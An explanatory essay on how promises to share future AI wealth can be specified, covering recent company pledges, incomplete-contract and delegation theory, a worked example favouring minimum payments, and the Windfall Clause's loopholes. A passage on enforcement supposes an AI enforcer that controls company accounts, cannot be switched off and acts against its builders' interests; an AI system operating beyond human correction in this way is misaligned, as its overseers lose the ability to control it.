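# Specifying redistribution obligations years in advance for a world transformed by AI

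## What a promise to share future AI wealth has to settle in advance

A redistribution obligation for advanced artificial intelligence is a commitment made today to share part of the wealth that the technology creates later. A company may take one on voluntarily, a legislature may impose one, or rival states may write one into a treaty. The controller is whoever holds the wealth and owes the payments, and the beneficiaries are the people or bodies entitled to them. The subject became practical in 2026, as the leading AI companies prepared to go public. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI had outlined several ways to share their fortunes but had not resolved how the plans would work, how transparent they would be or who would choose the recipients.

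Suppose a company announces, "We will give the public 10% of what our AI earns." The promise specifies a percentage, but a lawyer who had to collect the money would still need answers to seven questions.

| Term | Wording in the promise | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes | "we" | The company that signed, its subsidiaries, a later buyer, its suppliers? |
| Base | "what our AI earns" | Sales, profits, a rise in the share price, the savings that customers make? |
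| Share | "10%" | Flat or rising? Once or every year? |
| Trigger | "will" | Starting now, at the first profit, or above some threshold? |
| Beneficiaries | "the public" | One country or the world? Equal amounts or more for the poor? |
| Form of payment | "give" | Cash, company shares, free services, computing power? |
| Interpreter | none | Who decides a doubtful case? |

The choice of base, the quantity the controller owes a share of, can affect the payment more than the choice of percentage. Suppose the company sells $100 billion of AI services in a year, pays $70 billion for computing power and spends $25 billion on research and salaries. Ten percent of its sales is $10 billion, while 10% of its profit is $500 million. If the managers spent another $5 billion on research, the profit and the share owed from it would both fall to zero.

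Much of the income from AI also goes to companies other than its developer, so a promise in which "we" means the developer covers only part of it. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers it financing toward the cost. It also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock on 20 November 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, includes chip suppliers as well as developers among the companies that might share their proceeds.

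Percentages can be ambiguous too. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) sets out a pledge of 5% of the company's shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may also add a further 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above "a set baseline", but it doesn't have to. Suppose the value reaches ten times the baseline. If each 50% increase is measured against the original baseline, there have been 18 increases and the fund could hold 41% of the shares. If each is measured against the value at the previous increase, there have been five and the fund could hold 15%.

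"The public" is even less well defined. Anthropic's fund might donate to nonprofits or pay "specific populations" directly. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated giving the same 5% stake, in each leading AI company, to US sovereign funds. Elon Musk promised one share of his company SpaceX "to every kid in America", according to *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (The National, 2026). For a worldwide promise, Dennis and colleagues list other questions without answering them, including whether to allocate by country or by population, whether the poorest countries should get more or get it sooner, and whether to pay through governments or bypass them.

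The same study distinguishes three forms of payment: inputs such as computing power, access to AI systems, and money, including company shares. Money suits recipients best because they can spend it on anything. Access is harder to fix in advance because its price changes. Dennis and colleagues estimated that a month of moderate use of a leading model (a million tokens, or word fragments, in and a million out) cost about $18, roughly 9% of monthly GDP per head in India, and noted that prices were falling fast. If prices kept falling, a promise of two million tokens a month that looked generous then would be worth little after a few years, while a promise of $18 of access a month would buy more each year.

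The interpreter, the party that decides doubtful cases, has power over every other term. It may be the controller itself, a court, a panel or an AI system. Anthropic has chosen to put its fund in a limited liability company that it wholly owns, so Anthropic, the controller, will interpret its own promise unless the governance rules provide otherwise. Pollard and Grantham-Philips point out that such a company does not have to distribute at least 5% of its endowment, as a US foundation must, and can disclose less. The accounting scholar Brian Mittendorf told them that the announcement was closer to "an intention to do things in the future" than to an act.

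### Why drafters cannot fill every blank

A longer document would close some of these gaps but not all. Nearly every long agreement is an incomplete contract, meaning that it leaves the parties' duties open in some situation that may arise.

*Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe's toolkit for agreements that must outlast the arrival of advanced AI, distinguishes events nobody foresees from ordinary uncertainty. A person who tosses a coin does not know the result but can write one term for heads and another for tails. A person who rolls an unseen die with an unknown number of sides cannot list the possible results.

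Other events are foreseeable in outline but hard to describe. O'Keefe compares this to the position of a traveller who knows that the destination is Uzbekistan but has never been there. A drafter today can foresee companies that AI systems run without human staff, but would find it much harder to say which payments inside such a company should count as wages, profit or investment, since those categories developed around people who draw salaries and owners who draw dividends.

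Some events are easy to describe but impossible to prove to an outsider. O'Keefe borrows an example from the legal scholar Richard Craswell, in which the ideal contract would excuse a seller whenever her costs rise by more than 127%. That clause fails if a court cannot measure her costs, some of which may be lost opportunities that are hard to value. A clause on "profits from AI" has the same weakness when a company sells AI bundled with other products, because the company chooses how much of the price to attribute to AI.

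Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, gives two reasons for gaps in contracts: some events can't be foreseen or described in advance, and writing down every case is costly. Maskin also argues that indescribable events need not hurt parties who can put probabilities on their future gains and losses, but concedes that this may be too much to expect of real people. It is probably far too much to expect for an economy that AI has remade.

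Parties also sometimes leave terms unresolved on purpose, as Katz observes in *Contractual Incompleteness*. One reason may be that asking for a clause about the other side's bad faith can give offence, as O'Keefe notes. A company seeking public goodwill may also prefer a vague promise if it earns much of the credit that a precise one would.

### Rules, standards and discretion

A rule is a term whose content the drafters fix in advance, such as "10% of annual profits, payable on 31 March." A standard is a term that gets its content when someone applies it, such as "a fair share of the gains." Discretion is the power to decide, within limits, what a term requires in a given case, as when a board may set each year's payment anywhere between 5% and 15% of profits.

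A promise to share future AI wealth can misfire or be reneged on. It misfires when the result follows the wording but defeats the purpose. For example, if a company promises one share to every child and then splits each share into ten before the handover, giving each child one new share delivers only a tenth of the intended value. A company reneges when it escapes the promise, whether by openly breaking it, reinterpreting it, redefining its terms or forcing a renegotiation. It could redefine "our AI", for instance, by moving its models into a new affiliate and then reporting that "our AI" earned nothing.

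Speed limits show why neither rules nor standards are always better. O'Keefe cites Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner, who observed that a limit of 70 miles per hour permits some slow driving that is dangerous in the circumstances and forbids some fast driving that is safe. "Drive at a reasonable speed" would fit each case more closely, but somebody has to judge what is reasonable, and drivers cannot be sure of the answer beforehand. A single number works less well the more conditions vary, which favours standards for a promise about an unfamiliar economy, provided someone other than the payer does the judging.

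Courts do not enforce every standard. O'Keefe contrasts two American publishing disputes. In *Proteus Books*, the court upheld a duty to market books with "due professional skill and competence" because it could measure performance against the customs of the book trade. In *Pinnacle Books*, an author and a publisher had promised to use their "best efforts" to agree on a renewal, and the court refused to enforce the promise because it found no objective criteria for measuring effort. "A fair share of AI wealth" seems closer to the promise in *Pinnacle Books*, since no industry has a custom of sharing fortunes on that scale.

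### What remains after enforcement

The controller may refuse to pay, however well the promise is worded. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) objected that powerful parties have often broken deals with weaker ones. One proposed answer is to have an AI system enforce the promise once an interpreter has settled what it means. For instance, the system might control the company's accounts and transfer the beneficiaries' share each quarter without the board's consent. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) raises the possibility of AI systems that hold a party to its terms even when doing so goes against their builders' interests.

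Nobody has shown that such an enforcer would work, and outsiders might struggle to verify one. The discussion below assumes that it does work, and that it is loyal to the agreement, secure against tampering and impossible to switch off, so open breach is no longer a concern.

Even perfect enforcement can't fix a badly worded promise. If a company promises 10% of its profit and its managers reinvest every dollar so that there is no profit, the enforcer collects nothing each year. If it promises one share per child and then splits its stock, each child still gets one share, but that share is worth less. If it promises "a fair share", the enforcer can't act until someone decides how much that is, and if the company's own board decides, the enforcer can collect only what the board chose to pay.

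Under ordinary law, courts sometimes release a party from a contract when events destroy an assumption on which it rested, but this kind of enforcer cannot. In an illustration that O'Keefe quotes, a hotel owner pays a country club $1,000 a month for hotel guests to use the club. The hotel burns down, and the duty to pay ends. Courts rarely grant such a release. A shipowner who agreed on a flat rate from Texas to Iran must still deliver at that rate after the Suez Canal closes and the voyage grows from 10,000 miles to 13,000. Treaty law has a similar doctrine for a fundamental change of circumstances, but O'Keefe quotes a legal scholar's finding that no state had ever invoked it successfully in court.

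An enforcer that applies only the written terms would excuse payment only if the drafters had included an exception for changed circumstances. Including one is risky, because whoever controls the AI wealth would cite the transformation of the economy itself as grounds to stop paying.

### Why AI strains a long agreement

Leases, pensions and treaties often last for decades despite imperfect wording, partly because the world at the end of the term still resembles the world at the start. People still live mainly on wages, prices move within a familiar range, the signatory or an obvious successor still exists, and each side still needs something from the other. Advanced AI could quickly upset all of these conditions at once.

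The first issue to settle is wages, because so many economic measures assume them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that wages will gradually lose their primary role in an economy where labour's share of income falls steeply. Altman has written that the price of labour "will fall toward zero". A promised share of payroll would then be worth very little. The conditions that trigger payments could also fail. Official unemployment figures count only people who are looking for work, so a payment due to start at 15% unemployment might never start if people who lost their jobs gave up looking.

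Falling prices also distort a payment's base. Suppose a company's AI does a hundred times as much work as before and the unit price falls by 99%. Revenue stays the same, and so does a payment of 10% of revenue, even though the AI now does a far larger share of the world's work. If prices fell across the whole economy, a payment fixed in dollars would have the opposite problem, because its buying power would rise whether or not the controller had grown richer.

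Companies also change form, sometimes within weeks. Anthropic was a private company when it announced its fund on 18 October 2026. On 17 November it filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a step toward a public share sale, and by 20 November its stock was trading, with suppliers among the new owners. Anthropic had planned that change and could write terms to allow for it, but writing terms for a merger, a break-up or a government takeover fifteen years later would be much harder. Dennis and colleagues add that OpenAI was already planning in 2024 to abandon an early cap on investors' returns.

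The shift in bargaining power may matter most. A mining company still needs local workers and permits ten years after it signs a lease, so the community can press it to correct a bad term. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a future in which the people of developed economies lose the leverage they had from being essential to wealth creation. Beneficiaries could then ask for a correction but would have little to withhold if the controller refused. A renegotiation clause, which protects both sides in an ordinary contract, could become the controller's easiest way to escape its obligation.

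### The case for promising early

If the parties wait until the new economy is visible, the one that owes the money may have no reason to agree. Similarly, a homeowner and an insurer have to strike their bargain before lightning hits the house. Forethought argues that two rivals with similar chances of coming out ahead may each prefer a guaranteed half to an even chance of nearly everything or nearly nothing. Once one of them has won, the winner would only lose by agreeing to split.

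The same logic applies, though less strongly, to a single company's promise to the public. The company gives up profits it may never earn and gains goodwill now. Dennis and colleagues make this point about the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies commit in advance to donating part of any profits above a very high threshold. They suggest that companies are more likely to make clear public promises before large profits arrive, and that once the profits do arrive, the reputational benefit may not outweigh the cost of donating. They add that companies may be more likely to keep such promises if the commitments are legally binding from the start.

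Signing early is risky because people may give away things whose value they do not yet understand. To reduce that risk, O'Keefe's main recommendation is that the parties agree now to accept certain decisions that someone will make later, with knowledge of the changed economy, and set limits on how that person may decide. The choice of that person matters a great deal. If whoever controls the AI wealth may choose any payment between 5% and 15% of profits, and no longer needs anyone's goodwill, the beneficiaries should expect 5%.

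## Fixed rules, discretion and minimum payments compared in economic theory

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, argue that when a contract does not cover a decision about an asset, the asset's owner makes it. In their example, a publisher orders copies of a book from a printer, then learns that another print run would be profitable. The contract does not provide for one, so the owner of the printing press decides whether it happens. They call this power a residual right of control, meaning the right to decide every use of an asset that the owner has not signed away. It differs from a residual claim, which is a right to part of the money left over after a company has met its fixed obligations. A public fund that held non-voting shares in an AI company would have a residual claim but no residual right of control.

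The controller of AI wealth usually owns the models, the data centres and the accounts, so it decides most matters that its promise leaves open. Suppose a company promises a share of "revenue from AI services" and later uses most of its computing power to trade on financial markets for itself. Unless the promise covers trading gains, the company decides whether they count. Grossman and Hart note that even the right to audit may sometimes be a residual right, one that stays with the owner unless the contract assigns it to someone else. In that case, beneficiaries who had not asked for access to the books would have none.

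Ownership also affects who gains from later bargaining. In Grossman and Hart's model, the two sides have the same information and can renegotiate at no cost, so the extra print run goes ahead whenever it is worth more than it costs. But a printer who owns the press can refuse to do the run, and so gets more of the gain. People promised a share of AI wealth would be in a weaker position than the publisher, who can at least offer the printer money.

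The parties could try to fix this by writing a procedure for revising the terms into the contract. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, found that such procedures are severely limited, because the parties can always agree to replace the contract. For example, a clause that destroys part of the profit if the two sides disagree will not deter disagreement if both expect to reach a new deal before any profit is destroyed.

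### Contracts about events nobody can describe

Maskin's claim that indescribable events need not hurt the parties goes back to *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999). Maskin and Tirole propose that the parties write the contract in terms of what outcomes will be worth to them, and fill in the physical details once they can see them. The simplest case is the sale of a good that nobody can describe yet. When the time comes, the seller describes a good, and the buyer either accepts it at a price set years earlier or rejects it and pays nothing. If only the right good is worth that price to the buyer, the seller has an incentive to offer it.

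Harder cases need some way to catch lies. Maskin gives a procedure in which the price rises with the value that the buyer reports. Suppose the good is worth 10 to the buyer, who reports 6 to get a lower price. The seller can challenge the report. The buyer then pays a fine and must either buy the good for 8 or go without it. Someone who valued the good at 6 would go without. This buyer gains 2 by buying the good, which exposes the lie. If the buyer had gone without, the challenge would have failed and the seller would have owed a fine twice as large. If the fines are big enough, the buyer reports the true value and the seller doesn't challenge it.

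A promise of AI services might use a procedure like this, since a country that valued a medical AI system highly would choose differently from one that had little use for it. The procedure is harder to apply to a promise of money, because a company with $10 billion of profit and a company with $100 billion would both rather pay $1 billion than $2 billion. Their choice between payments would not show which is richer, unless wealth changes their attitude to risk. Maskin and Tirole acknowledge that measures of performance such as profit, which do not affect anyone's preferences once they are realised, "have to be describable ex ante" (in advance). A share of AI profits depends on such a measure, so even on the most optimistic theory of unforeseen events, the drafters have to define in advance the profits to be shared.

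The reply to Maskin and Tirole focused on renegotiation. In Maskin's procedure, the fine for a failed challenge must go to an outsider, because a buyer who stood to receive it would make valid challenges fail. But just before the fine is paid, both parties would gain by splitting the money between themselves instead, which again gives the buyer a reason to cheat. Two models published in journals in 1999, one by Ilya Segal and the other in Hart and Moore's *Foundations of incomplete contracts* (1998), examine parties who will want to trade one good out of a vast number but cannot tell in advance which one. According to Maskin's summary of the result, if these parties cannot stop themselves from renegotiating, no contract leaves them better off than having none.

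Maskin proposes replacing the fine with a gamble. After a failed challenge the challenger either pays or receives a large sum, with even odds. A challenger who dislikes risk will fear the gamble, while the other side gains nothing from it on average. Maskin and Tirole also question the assumption that rational parties cannot rule out renegotiation. The parties could register the contract publicly, and a single enforcement authority could invalidate any later one.

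An AI enforcer that refused all renegotiation would be such an authority, and would largely settle this part of the dispute in favour of Maskin and Tirole. But Hart pointed out to them that two parties can still undo a contract by dealing through a middleman, because each deal with the middleman counts as a new contract rather than a renegotiation. For instance, if an AI company could not buy out its beneficiaries at a discount, a friendly investment fund might buy their claims and then waive them. The enforcer would therefore have to watch third parties as well as the signatories.

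Refusing all renegotiation also blocks corrections that both sides want. In Grossman and Hart's example, the second print run happens only because the parties can strike a new deal. Maskin and Tirole avoid the problem because the parties in their model know the odds of each payoff. Tirole's (1999) survey of the field discusses the tension between assuming that people are this rational and assuming that they find it hard to foresee or describe events. A strict enforcer would hold the signatories of an AI promise to its terms even if they had misjudged the odds. It seems safer to allow amendments that an independent interpreter approves, and to set a minimum payment that no amendment can lower.

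Scott, in *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts*, objects that the theoretical mechanisms depend on perfect and costless enforcement, and that courts often lack the information to judge what the parties did. Assuming a perfect enforcer answers only the first objection, because an enforcer that always transferred the money could still not know how much the company had earned.

Hart and Moore (2004), in *Agreeing Now to Agree Later*, study a less ambitious kind of contract, in which the parties agree on a list of outcomes, rule out all others, and bargain later over which listed outcome to choose. A floor works this way because it rules out every payment below a minimum. Whether the beneficiaries receive more than the minimum depends on the later bargaining.

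### Why the best limit is often a minimum

The theory of delegation deals with a decision-maker who will know more than the drafters but wants something different. Bengt Holmström, in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1980), treated the problem as a choice of which actions to permit. The closer the decision-maker's aims are to the drafters', the more freedom the drafters should allow.

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, applied this approach to saving. A woman planning her savings does not yet know how much she will need to spend, so she wants some flexibility. She also expects to be tempted to overspend, so she wants to limit her later choices. Amador and colleagues found that the best plan always includes a minimum level of savings, and they derived the conditions under which that minimum is the only rule it needs.

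The rule sets a minimum because the temptation is to save too little, not too much. When a person prone to overspending nevertheless saves a lot, she probably has good reason to, and a cap on saving would only get in the way. When she saves very little, an outsider can't tell whether she has a real need or has given in to temptation. A controller that owes a share of AI wealth is in a similar position, with payments to the beneficiaries taking the place of saving. Since the controller would rather pay less, low payments are suspect and high payments need no limit.

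Governments face the same problem when they borrow. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Persistent Shocks* (Halac and Yared, 2014) studies a government that is biased towards present spending and privately knows how valuable that spending is. The paper notes that a fiscal constitution cannot provide for every shock, so some discretion may be best. In its model shocks persist, as the effects of AI presumably would. The best rule then lets earlier shocks change later limits. The government would choose a different rule if it could start again a few years later, so the original rule needs an enforcer that won't let it do so.

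Halac and Yared (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*, study fiscal rules when the available penalties are limited. Under a condition on how shocks are distributed, the best rule is a simple cap on the deficit, with the largest possible penalty for any breach. If penalties are weak and extreme shocks are rare, the government should break the cap in an extreme year. If penalties are strong, as they would be with a perfect enforcer, the best cap is one the government always keeps.

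A simple minimum payment is not always enough. In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov correct two results in Amador and colleagues' paper and show that the best contract can involve "money-burning", or deliberate waste. An AI promise might, for example, let the controller pay less in a bad year only if it also destroyed some of its own money to prove that the need was real. A government or company would probably struggle to defend such a clause in public.

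### A worked example

The following illustrative example comes from none of these papers. Let *t* be the right payment, meaning the one the parties would have agreed on if they had known what the economy would look like. At signing, every value of *t* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The controller learns *t* later but wants to pay only *t* − *b*, where *b* measures its temptation to underpay. The loss is the square of the gap between the actual payment and the right one, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss. Suppose *b* is 0.3.

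A fixed rule does best by requiring the midpoint, 1/2. Its average loss is 1/12, or 0.083, whatever the controller wants.

Under full discretion the controller always pays 0.3 too little, so the loss is *b*², or 0.09. This is slightly worse than the rule, and full discretion would do better only if *b* were below about 0.29. This comparison assumes that the controller can demand money from the beneficiaries when *t* is below 0.3. If payments cannot go below zero, which is already a kind of floor, the loss is 0.072.

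A floor does better than either. With *b* at 0.3, the best floor also happens to be 0.3. The controller pays the minimum whenever *t* is below 0.6, because it would like to pay less than 0.3 in all those cases. The right payment in them averages 0.3, so 0.3 is the best single number to require. The total loss has two parts:

- In the 60% of cases where the floor applies, the average loss is 0.03, which contributes 0.018.
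- In the other 40%, the controller underpays by 0.3, for a loss of 0.09, which contributes 0.036.

They total 0.054, about a third less than under the rule. For any *b* up to 1/2, the best floor is *b* and the loss is *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

An independent interpreter could replace the controller's judgment altogether. If the interpreter is unbiased and its mistakes do not depend on *t*, its loss equals the variance of those mistakes. It beats the floor if that variance is below 0.054, or a typical error of about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. That standard is not demanding, but bias would make it harder to meet. An interpreter that leaned towards the controller by 0.2 would lose 0.04 from the bias alone, so its typical random error would have to be below about 0.12 to beat the floor.

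### When the economy becomes less predictable

Suppose the right payment could now lie anywhere between 0 and 3, as it might if AI could make the controller far richer than anyone had expected. The effect of this wider range depends on whether the temptation grows too. The losses below are for drafters who know about the wider range and set the best rule and the best floor for it.

| Arrangement | *t* from 0 to 1, *b* = 0.3 | *t* from 0 to 3, *b* = 0.3 | *t* from 0 to 3, *b* = 0.9 |
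|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule at the midpoint | 0.083 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Full discretion | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Best floor | 0.054 | 0.078 | 0.486 |

If the temptation stays at 0.3, the fixed rule becomes by far the worst choice, and full discretion does nearly as well as the floor. If the temptation triples along with the range, every loss is nine times as large and the ranking does not change. Greater uncertainty therefore favors discretion only if the controller's temptation does not grow with the stakes. With AI wealth it probably would grow, because a controller that owes three times as much saves three times as much by underpaying by the same proportion, and it may also need public goodwill less.

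More realistically, the drafters do not foresee the change. They write their terms for a range of 0 to 1, and the range turns out to be 0 to 3. A fixed payment of 0.5 would then lose 1.75 on average. The old floor of 0.3 would lose 0.078 if the temptation had stayed the same, and 0.57 if it had tripled. The outdated floor does much less harm than the outdated rule in this example because the controller can still pay more when more is due.

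That result depends on a controller that wants to pay more when more is due, perhaps because of public pressure, its reputation or the views of its staff. A controller that wants to keep as much as it can will always pay the minimum. With such a controller, the old floor of 0.3 would produce a loss of 2.19, which is larger than the loss under the old fixed payment of 0.5. Drafters who expect the beneficiaries to lose all their leverage should set the floor as high as they would set a fixed payment, because the beneficiaries may never receive more than the floor.

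### The cost of deciding now or later

The worked example treats drafting and interpretation as free. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares the costs of rules and standards at each stage. A rule is expensive to work out in advance but then cheap to follow and apply. A standard is cheap to write, but people have to predict what it will mean and a judge has to work out its content afterwards. Rules tend to be worthwhile for situations that come up often, because the cost of drafting is spread over many cases. Standards suit rare and varied situations, many of which will never arise.

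A promise to share AI wealth involves both frequent and rare decisions. The parties will have to calculate a payment every year, which favours a rule. They may have to decide only once whether a company run entirely by AI systems is a successor to the one that signed, so drafting detailed rules for every possible form of successor would be largely wasted effort. Kaplow also separated the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex law, since a rule can include many exceptions and a judge can apply a standard crudely. The first ruling under a standard can also set a precedent that works as a rule in later cases.

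A bare standard such as "a fair share" gives its interpreter very little to work with. David Frydlinger and Oliver Hart, in *Overcoming Contractual Incompleteness* (2019), recommend that the parties agree on guiding principles, such as loyalty and equity, and use them to fill gaps in the contract. They are concerned with business partners who each sincerely believe that fairness entitles them to more. A partner who gets less than expected then cooperates grudgingly, and both lose. Agreeing on principles at the start brings their expectations closer together.

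This is only a partial remedy for beneficiaries who supply nothing the controller needs, because their resentment does not hurt the controller. Principles could still help an independent interpreter. For instance, a clause might state that the beneficiaries' share should not shrink because the company changes its legal form, and that doubtful cases should be decided against whichever side created the doubt. An interpreter could apply that clause to an affiliate or a merger that nobody had foreseen, and the controller would find it harder to argue that the promise did not apply.

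### A controller that can change the measure

Delegation models simplify a great deal. The worked example assumes that everyone who knew the facts would agree on the right payment, but real beneficiaries may disagree about what is fair even with full information. It also assumes that the size of the payment does not affect how much wealth there is to share. In practice, a high floor might discourage a company from investing, or encourage it to move to a country that does not recognise the promise.

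The most serious omission in the worked example is that the controller, who chooses how much to pay, may also be able to change the quantity on which the floor depends. If the floor is 3% of profits, a company that shifts all its profits to an affiliate outside the agreement has a minimum payment of zero, and so has as much discretion as if there were no floor. Governments can have the same power, as when a state's payments depend on a GDP figure it publishes itself.

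Drafters could tie the minimum payment to something outsiders measure, such as the electricity that independent utilities deliver to the company's data centres. The company could not reduce that figure by changing its accounts, but it could reduce it by building its own power plants. And if its chips became a hundred times more efficient, a minimum based on electricity use might fall even as the company grew much richer.

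## The Windfall Clause: a share of profits measured against the world economy

The Windfall Clause is a proposed pledge by AI companies to donate part of any extreme profits, measured against the size of the world economy, a figure that people outside the company calculate. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) set out the proposal in *The Windfall Clause* and credit the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) as an earlier source. A company that signs owes little or nothing in ordinary years. Its main obligation starts when its annual profits reach 1% of gross world product (GWP), the total output of the world economy. In 2018 that threshold would have been about $860 billion, nearly eight times the profit of Saudi Aramco, then the world's most profitable company.

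The threshold is a fraction of gross world product (GWP) because a profit that looks extraordinary today might look modest in a much larger economy. A fraction also adjusts for general changes in prices. If every price halved, profits and GWP would both halve, and the company would owe the same share as before. What the company owes still depends on how the contract defines profits and GWP. O'Keefe and colleagues define profits as income before income taxes and would take the GWP figure from a designated body such as the World Bank.

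### What a signatory would owe

The proposal's payment schedule is called the windfall function. In the illustrative version, each rate applies only to the profits inside its bracket, as in an income tax. The table shows those rates applied to a company whose profits equal 5% of GWP.

| Profits as a share of GWP | Rate | Company's profits in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% of GWP | 0 |
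| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% of GWP | 0.009% of GWP |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 4% of GWP | 0.8% of GWP |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | none | 0 |

A company whose profits equal about 5% of gross world product (GWP) would owe 0.809% of GWP, or about 16% of its profits. In 2018, it would have earned $4.3 trillion and paid $694 billion. The share owed rises with profits, from less than 1% for a company whose profits equal 1% of GWP to about 18% for one whose profits equal 10%.

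The brackets keep the total owed from jumping at any point, so an extra dollar of profit always leaves the company richer. The small payments below the 1% threshold are meant to give both sides practice while little is at stake, and to make it harder for the company to claim later that it never intended to be bound. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the numbers as a starting point and mention variants, including payment in company shares and a cap on investors' returns like OpenAI's.

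### Who could sue, and on what grounds

A signatory would make its promise to a distributor, an organisation that receives the money and either spends it or passes it on. As the other party to the contract, the distributor could sue if the company didn't pay. The proposal outlines three kinds of distributor: a fund whose experts make grants, a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and a fund that applies AI to the United Nations' development goals.

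American courts generally enforce promises made in exchange for something more readily than promises of gifts. If the distributor takes on duties in return, such as setting up aid programmes, the promise becomes part of an exchange. Even without such duties, under an influential summary of American contract law, a charitable pledge is binding whether or not anyone has relied on it. But California and New York require some action in response to the pledge, and O'Keefe and colleagues think creating the distributor would be enough.

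Shareholders might object that directors have no right to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. According to the proposal, courts judge such decisions by their expected cost at the time. For example, Facebook's grant of stock options to its chief executive in 2005 was reasonable when the company made it, with investors valuing the company at about $100 million, even though the options later yielded more than $5.3 billion.

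To estimate the cost of signing, O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year, the pledge would cost about $649 million in 2019, compared with the $414 million that the most generous corporate donor gave in 2015.

That argument weakens as a windfall gets closer, and the proposal itself calls the project time-sensitive. If the same payments were ten years away instead of 41, and the chance of a windfall were 10%, the pledge would cost about $170 billion. Directors could reply that a company with such prospects would also be worth far more, but they could no longer present the pledge as a cheap way to buy goodwill.

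A shareholder who waited for the windfall before suing would probably be too late. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, usually allow about three years for this kind of claim, and the period would start at the signing. They are also reluctant to cancel the contractual rights of an innocent third party, here the distributor.

### Profits that never reach the accounts

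Income before income taxes is a workable base for a company that sells services for money and reports its profit. But suppose an AI company lets its owners' other businesses use its data centres at cost. The owners receive computing power worth $4 trillion a year more than they pay for it, but the company reports no profit, so the distributor gets nothing.

O'Keefe and colleagues make no provision for benefits that owners receive in kind, such as cheap computing power. They discuss payment in kind only as a way to settle the debt, suggesting that a company might supply AI services to a distributor that asked for them. The distributor could argue that the owners' cheap computing power was a disguised dividend, relying on the duty of good faith that American law attaches to every contract. It would then have to value the benefit, and there would be no market price to use if the company never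 sold its most powerful systems to outsiders.

Reinvestment is a harder problem because much of it is legitimate. Accountants generally deduct research spending at once but spread the cost of a data centre over the years it is used. A company that reinvests everything in data centres may therefore still report a profit for a few years, until the yearly charges for older buildings and chips catch up with new spending.

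The proposal leaves this accounting question for later. It notes that a company might make unnecessary investments to hold its profits down, but it is also meant to let companies "prudently reinvest profits without the Clause punishing them". It gives no test for telling unnecessary investment from prudent reinvestment. A fast-growing company could argue every year that paying nothing now would mean a larger payment later, and the definition of profits doesn't limit how long it could keep doing so.

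One alternative base is market capitalisation, the total price of a company's shares, which O'Keefe and colleagues call especially promising. Investors pay for the profits they expect, so reinvestment would not hide the company's wealth, and managers could not easily lower the share price without angering shareholders. But a company might owe money in a year without profit, and a company whose shares did not trade would have no market price.

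### Splitting or selling the company

Because the rates rise with profits, a company can owe less by splitting into affiliates. Suppose the company at 5% of GWP splits into ten equal affiliates, each earning 0.5%. Each affiliate stays below the 1% threshold and owes 0.004% of GWP, so the ten together owe 0.04%. At 2018 GWP, the total payment would fall from $694 billion to $34 billion, and with fifty equal affiliates it would fall to zero.

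The proposal would bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earn them. Consolidated accounts already include majority-owned subsidiaries, and moving profits to cheat the distributor might count as fraud. This should stop a company from using shell companies to avoid its obligation, but it may not cover a genuine break-up, in which shareholders receive stock in ten independent companies with no common parent. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest extending the clause to all affiliates, but note that guarantees between sibling companies are harder to enforce than a parent's guarantee of its subsidiaries.

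A lower payment after a break-up may be reasonable, since no single company is then as dominant. But the same shareholders may own all ten companies, and the people whose jobs AI replaced are no better off. Drafters could protect the payment by requiring each successor to pay the rate the undivided company would have paid.

A signatory might also try to avoid the clause by selling its AI to a company that never signed. According to the proposal, the seller would gain nothing, because the clause would take its share of the sale price. In the proposal's example, the distributor receives two-thirds of the AI's value whether the company keeps the AI or sells it at full value.

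This reply works once everyone can see what the AI is worth, but not if the company sells it earlier. Suppose the AI has a 1% chance of being worth $30 trillion and is otherwise worthless. If the company keeps it and the clause takes two-thirds, the shareholders would get $100 billion on average. An outside buyer might pay $200 billion. In a world economy of $100 trillion, that sale would fall in the 1% bracket and cost the seller only $1 billion under the illustrative schedule, leaving the shareholders with almost twice as much as if the company had kept the AI. To prevent this, the contract would have to forbid the company from selling its AI to any buyer that refused to take on the obligation.

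### When the size of the world economy changes

The $488 billion payment in the 2060 example assumes a world economy of $268 trillion, an OECD forecast that may not allow for advanced AI. If AI made the economy ten times that size, the same $5 trillion profit would be less than 0.2% of GWP, and the company would owe about $23 billion. A relative threshold is meant to have this effect, because the company would no longer be so large compared with the rest of the economy. But the clause is also supposed to help people who lose their livelihoods to AI, and faster growth elsewhere would not necessarily reduce their number.

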